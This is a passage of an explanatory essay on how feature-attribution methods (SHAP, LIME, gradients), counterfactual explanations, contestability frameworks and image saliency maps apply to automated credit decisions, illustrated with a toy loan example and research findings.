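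For an adverse action notice, the other method suggested in the commentary is to compare the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. In the toy population, everyone who scores exactly 70 has a late payment and a short time in the job, so card use would be the only reason to report. If the lender also counts people with 80 points as "slightly above", the late payment and card use tie as the main reasons, with average attributions of −22.2 each, compared with −3.9 for the job.

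A lender could exploit this by trying several baselines and keeping the one that puts the least awkward reason first. The applicant would probably never know, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. A supervisor could limit this by asking the lender to fix its baseline in advance and record the reason for its choice.

### When methods disagree about the same decision

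The explanation also depends on the method chosen. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

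The researchers then measured agreement in these terms among LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on *gradients*, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. One of these methods, Integrated Gradients, adds up the responses along a path from a baseline to the case. The tests covered eight models and four datasets: criminal records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs.

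For a neural network applied to the criminal records, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so a feature that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. The methods agreed more on which five features ranked highest, but any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words.

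The methods sometimes agreed closely. When LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same patches of a photograph, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation was only 0.001 for two gradient methods that scored single pixels.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When one of the two explanations came from Kernel SHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time. The study does not measure how often conflicts arise, because Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement.

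Defenders of these methods reply that the methods measure different things. In the toy case, the gradient for the late payment at the applicant's own file is −50, so she would gain 50 without it. Its Shapley value of −35 is its share of the gap between her and a person with no marks. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because every attribution rests on its own assumptions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the choice of baseline and to how charts display the numbers.

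This reply explains much of the disagreement, but not the part caused by random sampling within one method. It also does not solve the lender's problem, because a notice has to list some reasons and omit others. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist on which researchers report assumptions, such as the value function and the baseline, with their results. An auditor could use this record, but it would not help an applicant who receives two reasons on a form.

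### What an additive attribution cannot reveal

Using a negative attribution to predict that more of the feature would lower the score further, as people often do, can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the gap between the case and the baseline, as local accuracy requires. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up a separate term for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

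Even in a model with one feature, an attribution doesn't show whether reducing that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose two lenders score people only by card use, and both give 100 points at 0% and 60 points at 60%. The first lender's score falls steadily in between, while the second's falls to 50 points at 50% and then climbs steadily back to 60. Compared with someone at 0%, an applicant at 60% gets an attribution of −40 from either model, because a complete method must account for the whole difference in score. If she reduced her card use to 55%, she would gain about three points with the first lender and lose five with the second.

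Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, they could construct a model that behaves that way and receives that attribution, by changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature raises the score. They have one worst-case chance of being right among models where it does, and another among models where it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

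The theorem applies only if the model type is flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks are, and the baseline extends beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood. It does not cover linear models or the toy loan, whose inputs are yes-or-no facts with no values in between. It also describes the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better.

The researchers therefore tested neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and, for 20 cases per network, used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers conclude that making a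 change and running the model again, many times if necessary, is a more reliable way to learn how the model responds.

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP's mathematics is wrong, because SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs and was never meant to predict the effect of changing one. But the theorem does undermine a common use of SHAP. A bank that tells an applicant to lower her card use because that feature has a large negative attribution is assuming that the attribution predicts the effect of the change.

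*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for features that largely carry the same information. No ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete, meaning without ties. If card use and card balance nearly always move together, one trained model may rely mainly on card use and an equally good one on the balance. When the ranking comes from a single model, retraining can flip it up to half the time. The paper does not treat this as a fault in SHAP, which calculates the right values for each model. It recommends averaging the attributions over several models and accepting ties. This makes the ranking stable, but a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons used by the model that refused her, and an average over other models may not match them.

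### Credit for features that did not matter

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a more basic objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They define relevance through logic instead of averages. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one of the smallest sets of facts that guarantee the output whatever the other facts are, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In the toy case, the late payment and high card use together guarantee a refusal, so time in the job is irrelevant to the decision. It still gets −10 because the attributions divide up the score. If the lender instead explained the decision, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance, time in the job would get zero.

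Switching to the decision does not always help, because a feature that is irrelevant to the decision can still get the largest score. The main example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing the first feature then makes no difference, while changing any one of the others turns the output into 1. Yet the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0.1719, and each of the others gets −0.1198.

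They then checked all 65,534 such functions of four features, leaving out the two whose output never changes. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature came first in at least one case. Across all individual cases, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one only about 10% of the time and came first about 0.2% of the time. The functions include many that no lender would use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but does not establish how common it is.

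The tree's average output over all 16 possible inputs is 3/16. When the first feature is 0, the average rises to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when that feature is 1. The Shapley value correctly records this effect, so the example does not require Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Shapley values measure how far a feature moves the output from the average, whereas logical relevance concerns what guarantees this particular output. A lender has to decide which of these counts as a "reason". For a notice meant to help a person find errors, the logical sense seems closer, because an applicant gains nothing by checking a fact that could not have changed the result.

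The experts' ratings reflect the other sense. For including only features that influence the output, Sovrano and colleagues gave exact Shapley values 5 out of 5 and LIME 2 out of 5. They added that estimates such as Kernel SHAP's can be less faithful. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compared exact values with SHAP's estimates on several datasets and counted the pairs of features that SHAP put in the wrong order. Marques-Silva and Huang report that these experiments suggest little or no correlation between the exact values and the estimates.

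### Three tests of faithfulness

If methods disagree, an obvious next step is to test which explanation is most faithful. Researchers have many such tests, and most follow the same plan: change some inputs, run the model again and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Let s(x) be a score that is higher the more strongly the model supports the output, such as the points a refused applicant has lost. Three widely used measures are:

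- *Infidelity* tests the attributions as predictions. For each change I to the inputs, it takes the change in s that the attributions φ predict, subtracts the actual change, and squares the difference. Infidelity is the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over many changes, and lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* tests a short list R of important features by keeping only those. It is s(x) − s(only R kept), and lower is better, since a good list should support the output almost alone.
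- *Comprehensiveness* removes the listed features and keeps the others. It is s(x) − s(R removed), and higher is better, since the output should lose its support without them.

Even a single measure can favour either of two explanations, depending on which removals it tests. One explanation of the toy loan is its Shapley values (35, 25 and 10 points lost), and another is the points she would regain by removing each mark alone (50, 40 and 10). If infidelity tests only the removal of single marks, the second explanation has no error and the Shapley values have an average squared error of 150. If it tests only the removal of all three marks at once, the Shapley values have no error, while the second explanation has a squared error of 900 because it predicts a change of 100 points instead of 70.

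Different measures can conflict as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features and an output of 20 for the case in question. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then scored three explanations, taking the two highest-rated features as the short list:

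| Explanation | Attributions | Short list | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Explanation A has zero infidelity because it exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. It has the worst sufficiency, though, because features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1. The output depends heavily on feature 1, but that feature adds little without features 3 and 4. B beats C on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone give an output of 7, against 6 for features 3 and 4. C beats B on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves an output of only 1, while removing 2 and 3 leaves 5.

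The example proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are frequent. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in a common form and found that all of them require an explanation's claim about the model to be correct. The measures differ in how they define that claim, which changed inputs they use to check it, and how they combine the results. A list of features, for example, could mean either that the output needs those features or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve this disagreement about the concept, and that someone has to justify one version for a particular use.

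### What the setting of a credit notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues try this out on a procedure for adverse action notices that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, using Shapley values with a single baseline. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

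They show mathematically that this ranking is equivalent to a faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile and checks whether her score improves more when the groups contain more of the factors in the notice. The procedure needs a justification for its choice of reference profile and for how it treats factors that act together.

They find that the setting gives real guidance on which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. The commentary's example of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark supports this choice. The law's educational purpose also supports it, because a person learns more from how she fell short of qualifying than from how she differs from an outstanding customer. The bank's procedure allows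 such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The toy case supports this argument only in part, because choosing a reference near the pass mark still leaves more than one possible baseline. It excludes the applicant with no marks, but three kinds of accepted applicant score 70 or 80. Depending on which one the lender uses, the main reason for her rejection is her card use or her late payment. The closest of them, with 70 points, also has a late payment, so a notice based on that baseline would mention only card use. If her late payment was a bank's error, she would have no reason to check it.

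Shanklin and colleagues find considerations on both sides of how to score factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the predicted risk by 4 units, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values give 2 units to each of the interacting factors, so a notice giving an applicant two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of her card use was wrong, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

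Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would be assigned any of it, and the notice might omit a real reason for the refusal. Shapley values divide the penalty, which at least assigns each factor a share. Regulation B doesn't specify how to rank the joint effects of several factors, and Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule.

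A lender using a readable model can list a combination of features as one reason instead of dividing its effect among them. With a black box, the lender would first have to discover the combination, which a list with one number per feature does not show.

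## Can a person use an explanation to change or contest a decision?

An applicant who learns that a late payment lowered her score by 35 points still does not know what would have got her the loan. A *counterfactual explanation* describes which changes to the facts would have produced a different decision. The CJEU suggested that such an explanation might be enough under the GDPR. The applicant may then change those facts and apply again, or argue that the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation that helps with one can be useless for the other.

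### The nearest case with a different outcome

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to inform people without explaining how a model works. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The statement assumes that every other fact stays the same.

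To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered file x′ that is close to the real file x but gets the wanted output y′:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d measures the distance between the two files. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises differing from the real facts. In practice the computer gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the data, which is the reverse of training.

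For the refused applicant with 30 points, three single changes are possible:

| Changed fact | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment in the past year | 80 | Granted |
| Card use below half the limit | 70 | Granted |
| Two years or more in the job | 40 | Refused |

Either of the first two changes would reverse the refusal. She can lower her card use this month by paying off part of the balance, but the late payment will count against her until a year has passed.

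### What "nearest" leaves to the lender

The formula does not say how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. Dividing by it lets features that vary widely change more, and adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged.

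This measure can't be used in the toy case. Most people have none of the three marks, so each median deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the lender uses the standard deviation instead, the distance is 2.0 for lowering card use and 2.5 for removing the late payment. Lowering card use is then "nearest" only because high card use is more common in the population. A lender that reports just the nearest counterfactual would not mention the late payment.

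A poor distance measure can also produce impossible people. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but with plain squared distances the search gave it values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the recommended distance, the search left grades unchanged and altered only the exam score and, for black students, race.

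The lender also decides which features the search for a counterfactual may change. People cannot act on advice to be younger or of another ethnicity, so a search for practical advice leaves such features out. But a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the result depended on race, and a search that leaves race out cannot find that evidence. Even when the search can change race, a counterfactual that doesn't include it does not prove that race had no effect, because other counterfactuals may include it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that a single counterfactual cannot serve both purposes, because discrimination claims usually concern facts that a person cannot change and so cannot use in planning.

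Even after these choices are made, there may be many true answers. There are seven ways to remove one or more of the refused applicant's marks, and six of them get her the loan. With 20 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million combinations to consider. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, but someone still has to choose them. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) collects 27 methods for doing this. Their aims partly conflict: a small total change, few changed facts, a realistic result, or advice that will still hold if the model changes. Some methods search only among real past cases, which avoids impossible people but works badly if few past applicants resemble the person asking.

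### From a changed file to a changed life

A counterfactual changes an entry in a person's file, but she has to act to make that change, and her action may change other entries too. If the applicant pays off her card balance with money she had set aside for bills, she may cause another late payment. If she waits a year for the old late payment to lapse, her time in her job will also have increased by a year.

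Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent. They argued that this is reasonable for someone checking her records, because one wrong entry does not make another wrong. That argument does not help a person who wants advice. They also thought it was too much to expect firms to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three kinds of advice:

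- A *counterfactual explanation* names the cheapest altered file that the model would accept.
- *Causal recourse* names the cheapest action that makes acceptance likely, taking into account what else the action would change.
- *Improvement-focused recourse* names the cheapest action that makes it likely that the person will actually be qualified.

Their example is a firm that uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree makes someone a better programmer. GitHub activity mostly results from already being a good programmer, and software can fake it by posting small changes every day. The first two kinds of advice may recommend faking activity if that is easier than earning a degree, but the third would not.

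### Advice that expires

A lender that retrains its model may refuse someone who followed its advice exactly. The refused applicant faces this risk because lowering her card use takes her to 70 points, with nothing to spare. If the lender raised the pass mark to 80, she would also need two years in her job, so safer advice would be harder for her to follow. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies this trade-off between keeping advice valid after a limited change in the model and making it easy to follow. Comparisons of such methods need some caution. Ahmed and colleagues point out that earlier software for comparing them did not systematically check that its versions reproduced the published results.

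König and colleagues show that advice on how to get a better decision can cause the model to change. If a firm tells thousands of applicants to be more active on GitHub, activity stops being a sign of skill. The firm's next model then gives activity no weight, so people who followed the advice are rejected again.

They tested this on five artificial datasets and on real data about first-year college grades. They assumed that every rejected person followed the advice, retrained the model on a mixture of old and new cases, and counted how many of these people it accepted. On the college data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and for causal recourse. The rate did not change in any of the tests for improvement-focused recourse. The size of the fall depends on the design, in which the researchers made a symptom of success easier to change than a cause. The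 experiments show how badly such advice can fail, but give little evidence of how often it does.

Even advice to improve can fail in theory. In one constructed case, a firm accepts people whose chance of being qualified is above one half. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, and the firm accepts them all. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to lack an ability the model has no data on. When they earn a degree, only about 18% of them are qualified. Once such people make up a fifth of the training data, a model trained on that data rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had it all along.

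For loans, the danger depends on why a feature predicts repayment. If applicants cut their card use by spending less, they probably become safer borrowers. If they move the debt to a lender that does not report it, card use will gradually become a worse predictor of repayment. Advice aimed at making applicants more likely to repay would exclude moving the debt, but to give such advice, the lender would need to know what causes repayment, and its loan records alone do not show that.

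Wachter and colleagues suggest that a firm could keep the old model for people who have received advice, or promise by contract to accept them if they meet the stated condition within a certain time. Either option protects the applicant, but a lender would then have to grant some loans that its newer model rates as bad, so it has a reason to promise little or keep the period short.

### Disputing a decision instead of adapting to it

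An applicant who seeks recourse does not question the refusal and has to do the work of changing the outcome. *Contestability* is the possibility of showing that a decision was wrong and having it overturned. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat it as recourse's counterpart in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A person seeking recourse accepts that she would probably not repay the loan and tries to change both that fact and the decision, while a person contesting the decision holds that she would have repaid all along.

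They measure decisions by the lender's own aims, which are to lend to people who will repay and to accept a certain risk of being wrong. This yields four claims an applicant might try to prove, from weakest to strongest:

| Term | What it means in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model misestimates the chance of repayment for her or someone with a similar file |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender makes a wrong decision about her or someone with a similar file |
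| Epistemically contestable | The lender's decision about her is wrong, given her true facts and how likely people with those facts are to repay |
| Normatively contestable | The lender refused her, and she would in fact have repaid |

One of the last two claims can be true while the other is false. A lender that requires an 85% chance of repayment knowingly refuses many people who would have repaid, and those refusals are correct under its own policy. Only these two claims concern the applicant's own case and give the lender a reason to reverse its decision.

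Earlier authors expected explanations to be enough for a person to change or contest a decision. Mostowy argued that the GDPR's right to contest a decision implies a right to have it explained, preferably through counterfactuals or by letting the person experiment with the model. Mostowy's opening example was an Uber driver who lost his job after two years and learned only that the company suspected "fraudulent activities". Wachter and colleagues noted that a person who knows which facts mattered can check those few entries instead of tens of thousands.

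### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues reply that common explanations, even combined with sound common sense, prove only the two weaker claims. In their example from German credit records, a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, and the nearest counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one. If the two requests deserve the same decision, one of the tree's decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval, in which case the refusal was correct.

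Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 50%, and its model doubles every true chance below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender rightly refuses the loan. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is approved by mistake. The counterfactual exposes a real error in the model, but the first applicant still has no claim to a loan, because an accurate estimate would also have led to a refusal.

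LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case, gives even less support for contesting a decision. For the same German applicant, it showed that asking for more money raised the estimated chance of approval. If larger loans are riskier, as common sense suggests, and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, then some of the estimates are wrong. All the decisions may still be right, because an estimate of 80% leads to the same loan as the true figure of 60% would.

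*Anchors*, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, gives a rule instead of weights. The method looks for a few facts that are enough to fix the decision whatever happens to the others. It tests a candidate rule B on altered copies of the person's file and calculates

precision(B) = share of the copies satisfying B that get the same decision as the original

In the toy case, half of the possible copies with a late payment are refused, so "late payment" alone has a precision of 50%. "Late payment and high card use" has 100% precision and is the anchor. Unlike attributions, the anchor shows which combination decided the case. It is also close to Marques-Silva and Huang's logical definition of a reason, except that an anchor only has to hold for a large share of nearby copies.

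An anchor can conflict with a rule that people consider sound. A second tree, trained on the same German data, refused everyone with certain kinds of current account who wanted a loan lasting more than 31 months. If applicants with good savings deserve such a loan, the tree was wrong about the ten people in the training data who fell under both rules. This doesn't help an applicant who is not among the ten. An applicant with good savings can argue that the savings rule entitles her to the loan, but her argument rests on that rule and her savings, so she hardly needs the anchor.

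The examples show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. The tree in the first example was right about 68% of test cases, which is less accurate than approving everybody, since 70% of borrowers in the data were good. The argument doesn't depend on the tree's low accuracy, because nearly every model makes mistakes about someone, and finding a mistake in a nearby case is little evidence about the case in dispute.

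### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a refusal

*Predictive multiplicity* is the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender repeats its training 100 times with different random settings and gets 100 models that are equally good overall. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whatever the right decision is, at least 30 models have it wrong, so

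chance that a model picked at random is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

which here is 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure, based on models that they have not chosen with the applicant in mind.

The figure is a good reason to review the decision, but it seems too weak to reverse it alone. The lender can answer that most of the models agree with the refusal. The applicant's case is much stronger if 90 of the 100 models would approve her and the lender happens to use one of the other ten. Even if all 100 agree, the refusal could still be wrong, because models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

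*Wrong data* is the most convincing ground for contesting a decision. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's late payment in error, and she has a statement showing that she paid on time. Once the entry is corrected, the lender's own model gives her 80 points and approves the loan. The lender cannot reject this argument without doubting its model. If the error had been in her time in the job, correcting it would have left her at 40 points, and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of altered files, so that they can find out which errors matter.

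Such a what-if query is a counterfactual that the applicant chooses herself, so the old and new views differ less than they first appear to. The counterfactual tells her which entry to check, and she wins the case with the bank statement. But she cannot rely on the lender's choice of counterfactual. If the lender sends her only the one about card use, she has no reason to look at the late payment. Huang and Grote make the same objection with a mortgage applicant whose debts the bank has recorded wrongly. Errors can be anywhere in the record, so they think it is simpler for the bank to show the applicant all of it and ask whether it is correct.

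The third kind of evidence consists of *neglected facts*, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student whose work is flagged by software as cheating can produce her drafts and notes. The refused applicant might have savings larger than the loan, a fact the model never received. The researchers prove that a lender with ideal models would, on average, make no more mistakes with additional facts than without them.

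That proof works only for a threshold of 50%, so it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. Suppose a lender requires an 85% chance of repayment, and everyone in a group has a 90% chance. The lender approves them all and makes the wrong decision for 10% of them. If a new fact splits the group into halves with chances of 100% and 80%, the lender refuses the second half and makes the wrong decision for 40% of the whole group. It has still done better by its own standards, because it treats a bad loan as much worse than a lost customer. Applicants also choose what to send in and will leave out unfavourable facts, so a lender has some reason to discount what it receives. No model exists for most of the facts they send, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

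Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The case is strongest for neglected facts, because Article 22 gives a person the right to express her view. The case for predictive multiplicity relies on recital 71, a non-binding provision that firms should minimise the risk of errors. Lenders can also object to the cost of training many models and the risk of exposing trade secrets. The researchers reply that if a firm cannot support a challenge properly, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

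### Who chooses the questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for useful evidence. They count information as supporting contestability if it is enough to start a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant's odd result might meet that standard, since a tree that rewards asking for 38 more warrants human review.

When the complaint is discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside, counterfactuals can also prove more than an error in a similar case. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji. It would have accepted him with another year of experience, and it would also have accepted him if he were white. The second counterfactual is about his own case and supports a complaint even if the first describes a smaller change, but the employer would rather report the first. Checking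 one forbidden feature at a time is not enough, because a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. The number of combinations to check doubles with each additional feature.

In another example, a hospital's model predicts that a patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, presumably since vegan diets often contain little iron. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual "if you were not vegan" that the prediction relied on his diet, but he needs medical knowledge to see why that pattern does not fit his case.

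Huang and Grote therefore propose that people ask the model their own questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Mostowy's preference for experiments is consistent with this proposal. The number of questions is limited because answers reveal information about the model and sometimes other people's data. In the toy case, seven questions would expose the whole formula. A low limit protects the lender but makes the applicant more likely to miss the question that matters, and case workers cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

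### Would a justification serve her better?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks this whole discussion is wrong to start from technical explanations, which arose from the needs of developers. Weights or formulas give a borrower nothing to act on. She needs a *justification*: the facts of her case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument leading from them to the decision. Górski compares the lender to a judge. A judge who relies on an expert must say more than that the expert has decided, though nobody expects the judgment to describe what happened in the judge's brain.

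Górski finds support for requiring a justification in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Under European guidelines on the GDPR, firms should likewise explain why the data they use are relevant. Such a justification would give the applicant a reason for the extra 30-point penalty, which neither the formula nor a counterfactual provides. She could then challenge that reason, for example by showing that she paid late because she was in hospital.

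The evidence that technical explanations fail is weaker than Górski's conclusion suggests. It comes largely from tests in which lawyers, including tax lawyers, found the output of explanation tools strange. In one test, they saw passages of text with the most influential words marked. Their reactions are a poor guide to how borrowers would respond to a sentence such as "with card use below half your limit, you would have got the loan". Górski's own overview lists counterfactuals and recourse among the methods that give people something to act on, so the criticism applies mainly to weights and formulas.

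The greater danger is that a justification can be persuasive but false, for example if it defends the refusal by citing savings that the model never used. That justification would not meet the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles actually applied, and it would lead her to contest the wrong fact. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical tools, but concedes that they invent facts and proposes supporting them with a layer of fixed logical rules. The need for this support shows that a justification still depends on a faithful explanation of the decision.

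The comparison with a judge also leaves out the right to appeal. A judge's reasons are valuable to the losing side because a higher court can set the judgment aside if they are wrong. A lender's justification gives an applicant similar protection only if the lender has to decide again when she refutes it.

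## What do techniques built for images and text explain?

The explanations so far cite facts, such as a late payment, that an applicant can look up and dispute. Suppose the lender also asks for a scanned payslip and uses a neural network to flag payslips that someone may have altered. The network's inputs are pixels, and a single pixel gives the applicant nothing to check or change. A single word means more than a single pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it, as "late" does in "never late" and "always late".

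*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2020) contrasts the features that people built by hand from raw data in older systems with those that a deep network (one with many layers) learns from the data itself. People can generally understand the hand-built features but usually not the learned ones. Explanation techniques for images and text therefore either use the internal structure of one type of network or add an intermediate step that people can name.

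### How a saliency map works

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps from gradients, the output's responses to tiny changes in the input. Close to a particular image, the network's score S for a class such as "dog" behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

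S(I) ≈ w · I + b

I is the image, and w holds one gradient for each pixel and colour channel. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these gradients. Each pixel's brightness on the map is the size of its largest gradient across the colour channels.

The best-known later method, Grad-CAM, comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. In the last layer of this kind, each detector produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid that records where it found its pattern. Grad-CAM has four steps:

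1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps A¹, A² and so on.
2. Calculate how strongly the class score y responds to each cell of each feature map.
3. Average these responses over the Z cells of a map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the weighted maps, set negative cells to zero, and stretch the result over the image: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

A small network might have two feature maps that divide the payslip into quarters. The first map responds to uneven print and has the value 4 in the bottom right quarter. The second responds to an employer's stamp and has the value 3 in the top left. All other cells are zero. If the weights for the class "altered" are 0.5 for the first map and −0.4 for the second, the bottom right quarter gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The top left gets −0.4 × 3 = −1.2, which is set to zero because it is negative.

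The map therefore colours only the bottom right quarter, where the pay figure is. It leaves out the stamp, which made the network less likely to classify the document as suspicious. It also doesn't show that the network was responding to uneven print. We know about the print only because we were told what each detector in this example responds to, and the detectors in a real network have no labels. The applicant might just as easily conclude that the amount or a coffee stain was the cause.

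### The horse classifier

A map that shows only a location can still expose a serious fault. The best-known case is the horse classifier that relied on a copyright mark. Mostowy calls the classifier a deep neural network, but *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the original study, reports the fault in an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small image patterns.

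The researchers used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the output. For some horse photographs, most of the relevance lay in the bottom left corner, on a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, but nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 images. A deep network trained on the same images relied on the horse and rider instead.

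The researchers then edited the photographs. Removing the tag greatly reduced the older model's confidence in the answer "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". This experiment is stronger evidence than the map because it shows directly that the tag affected the older model's answer.

Deep networks can have the same fault. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a network that used watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

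### Maps that hardly depend on the network

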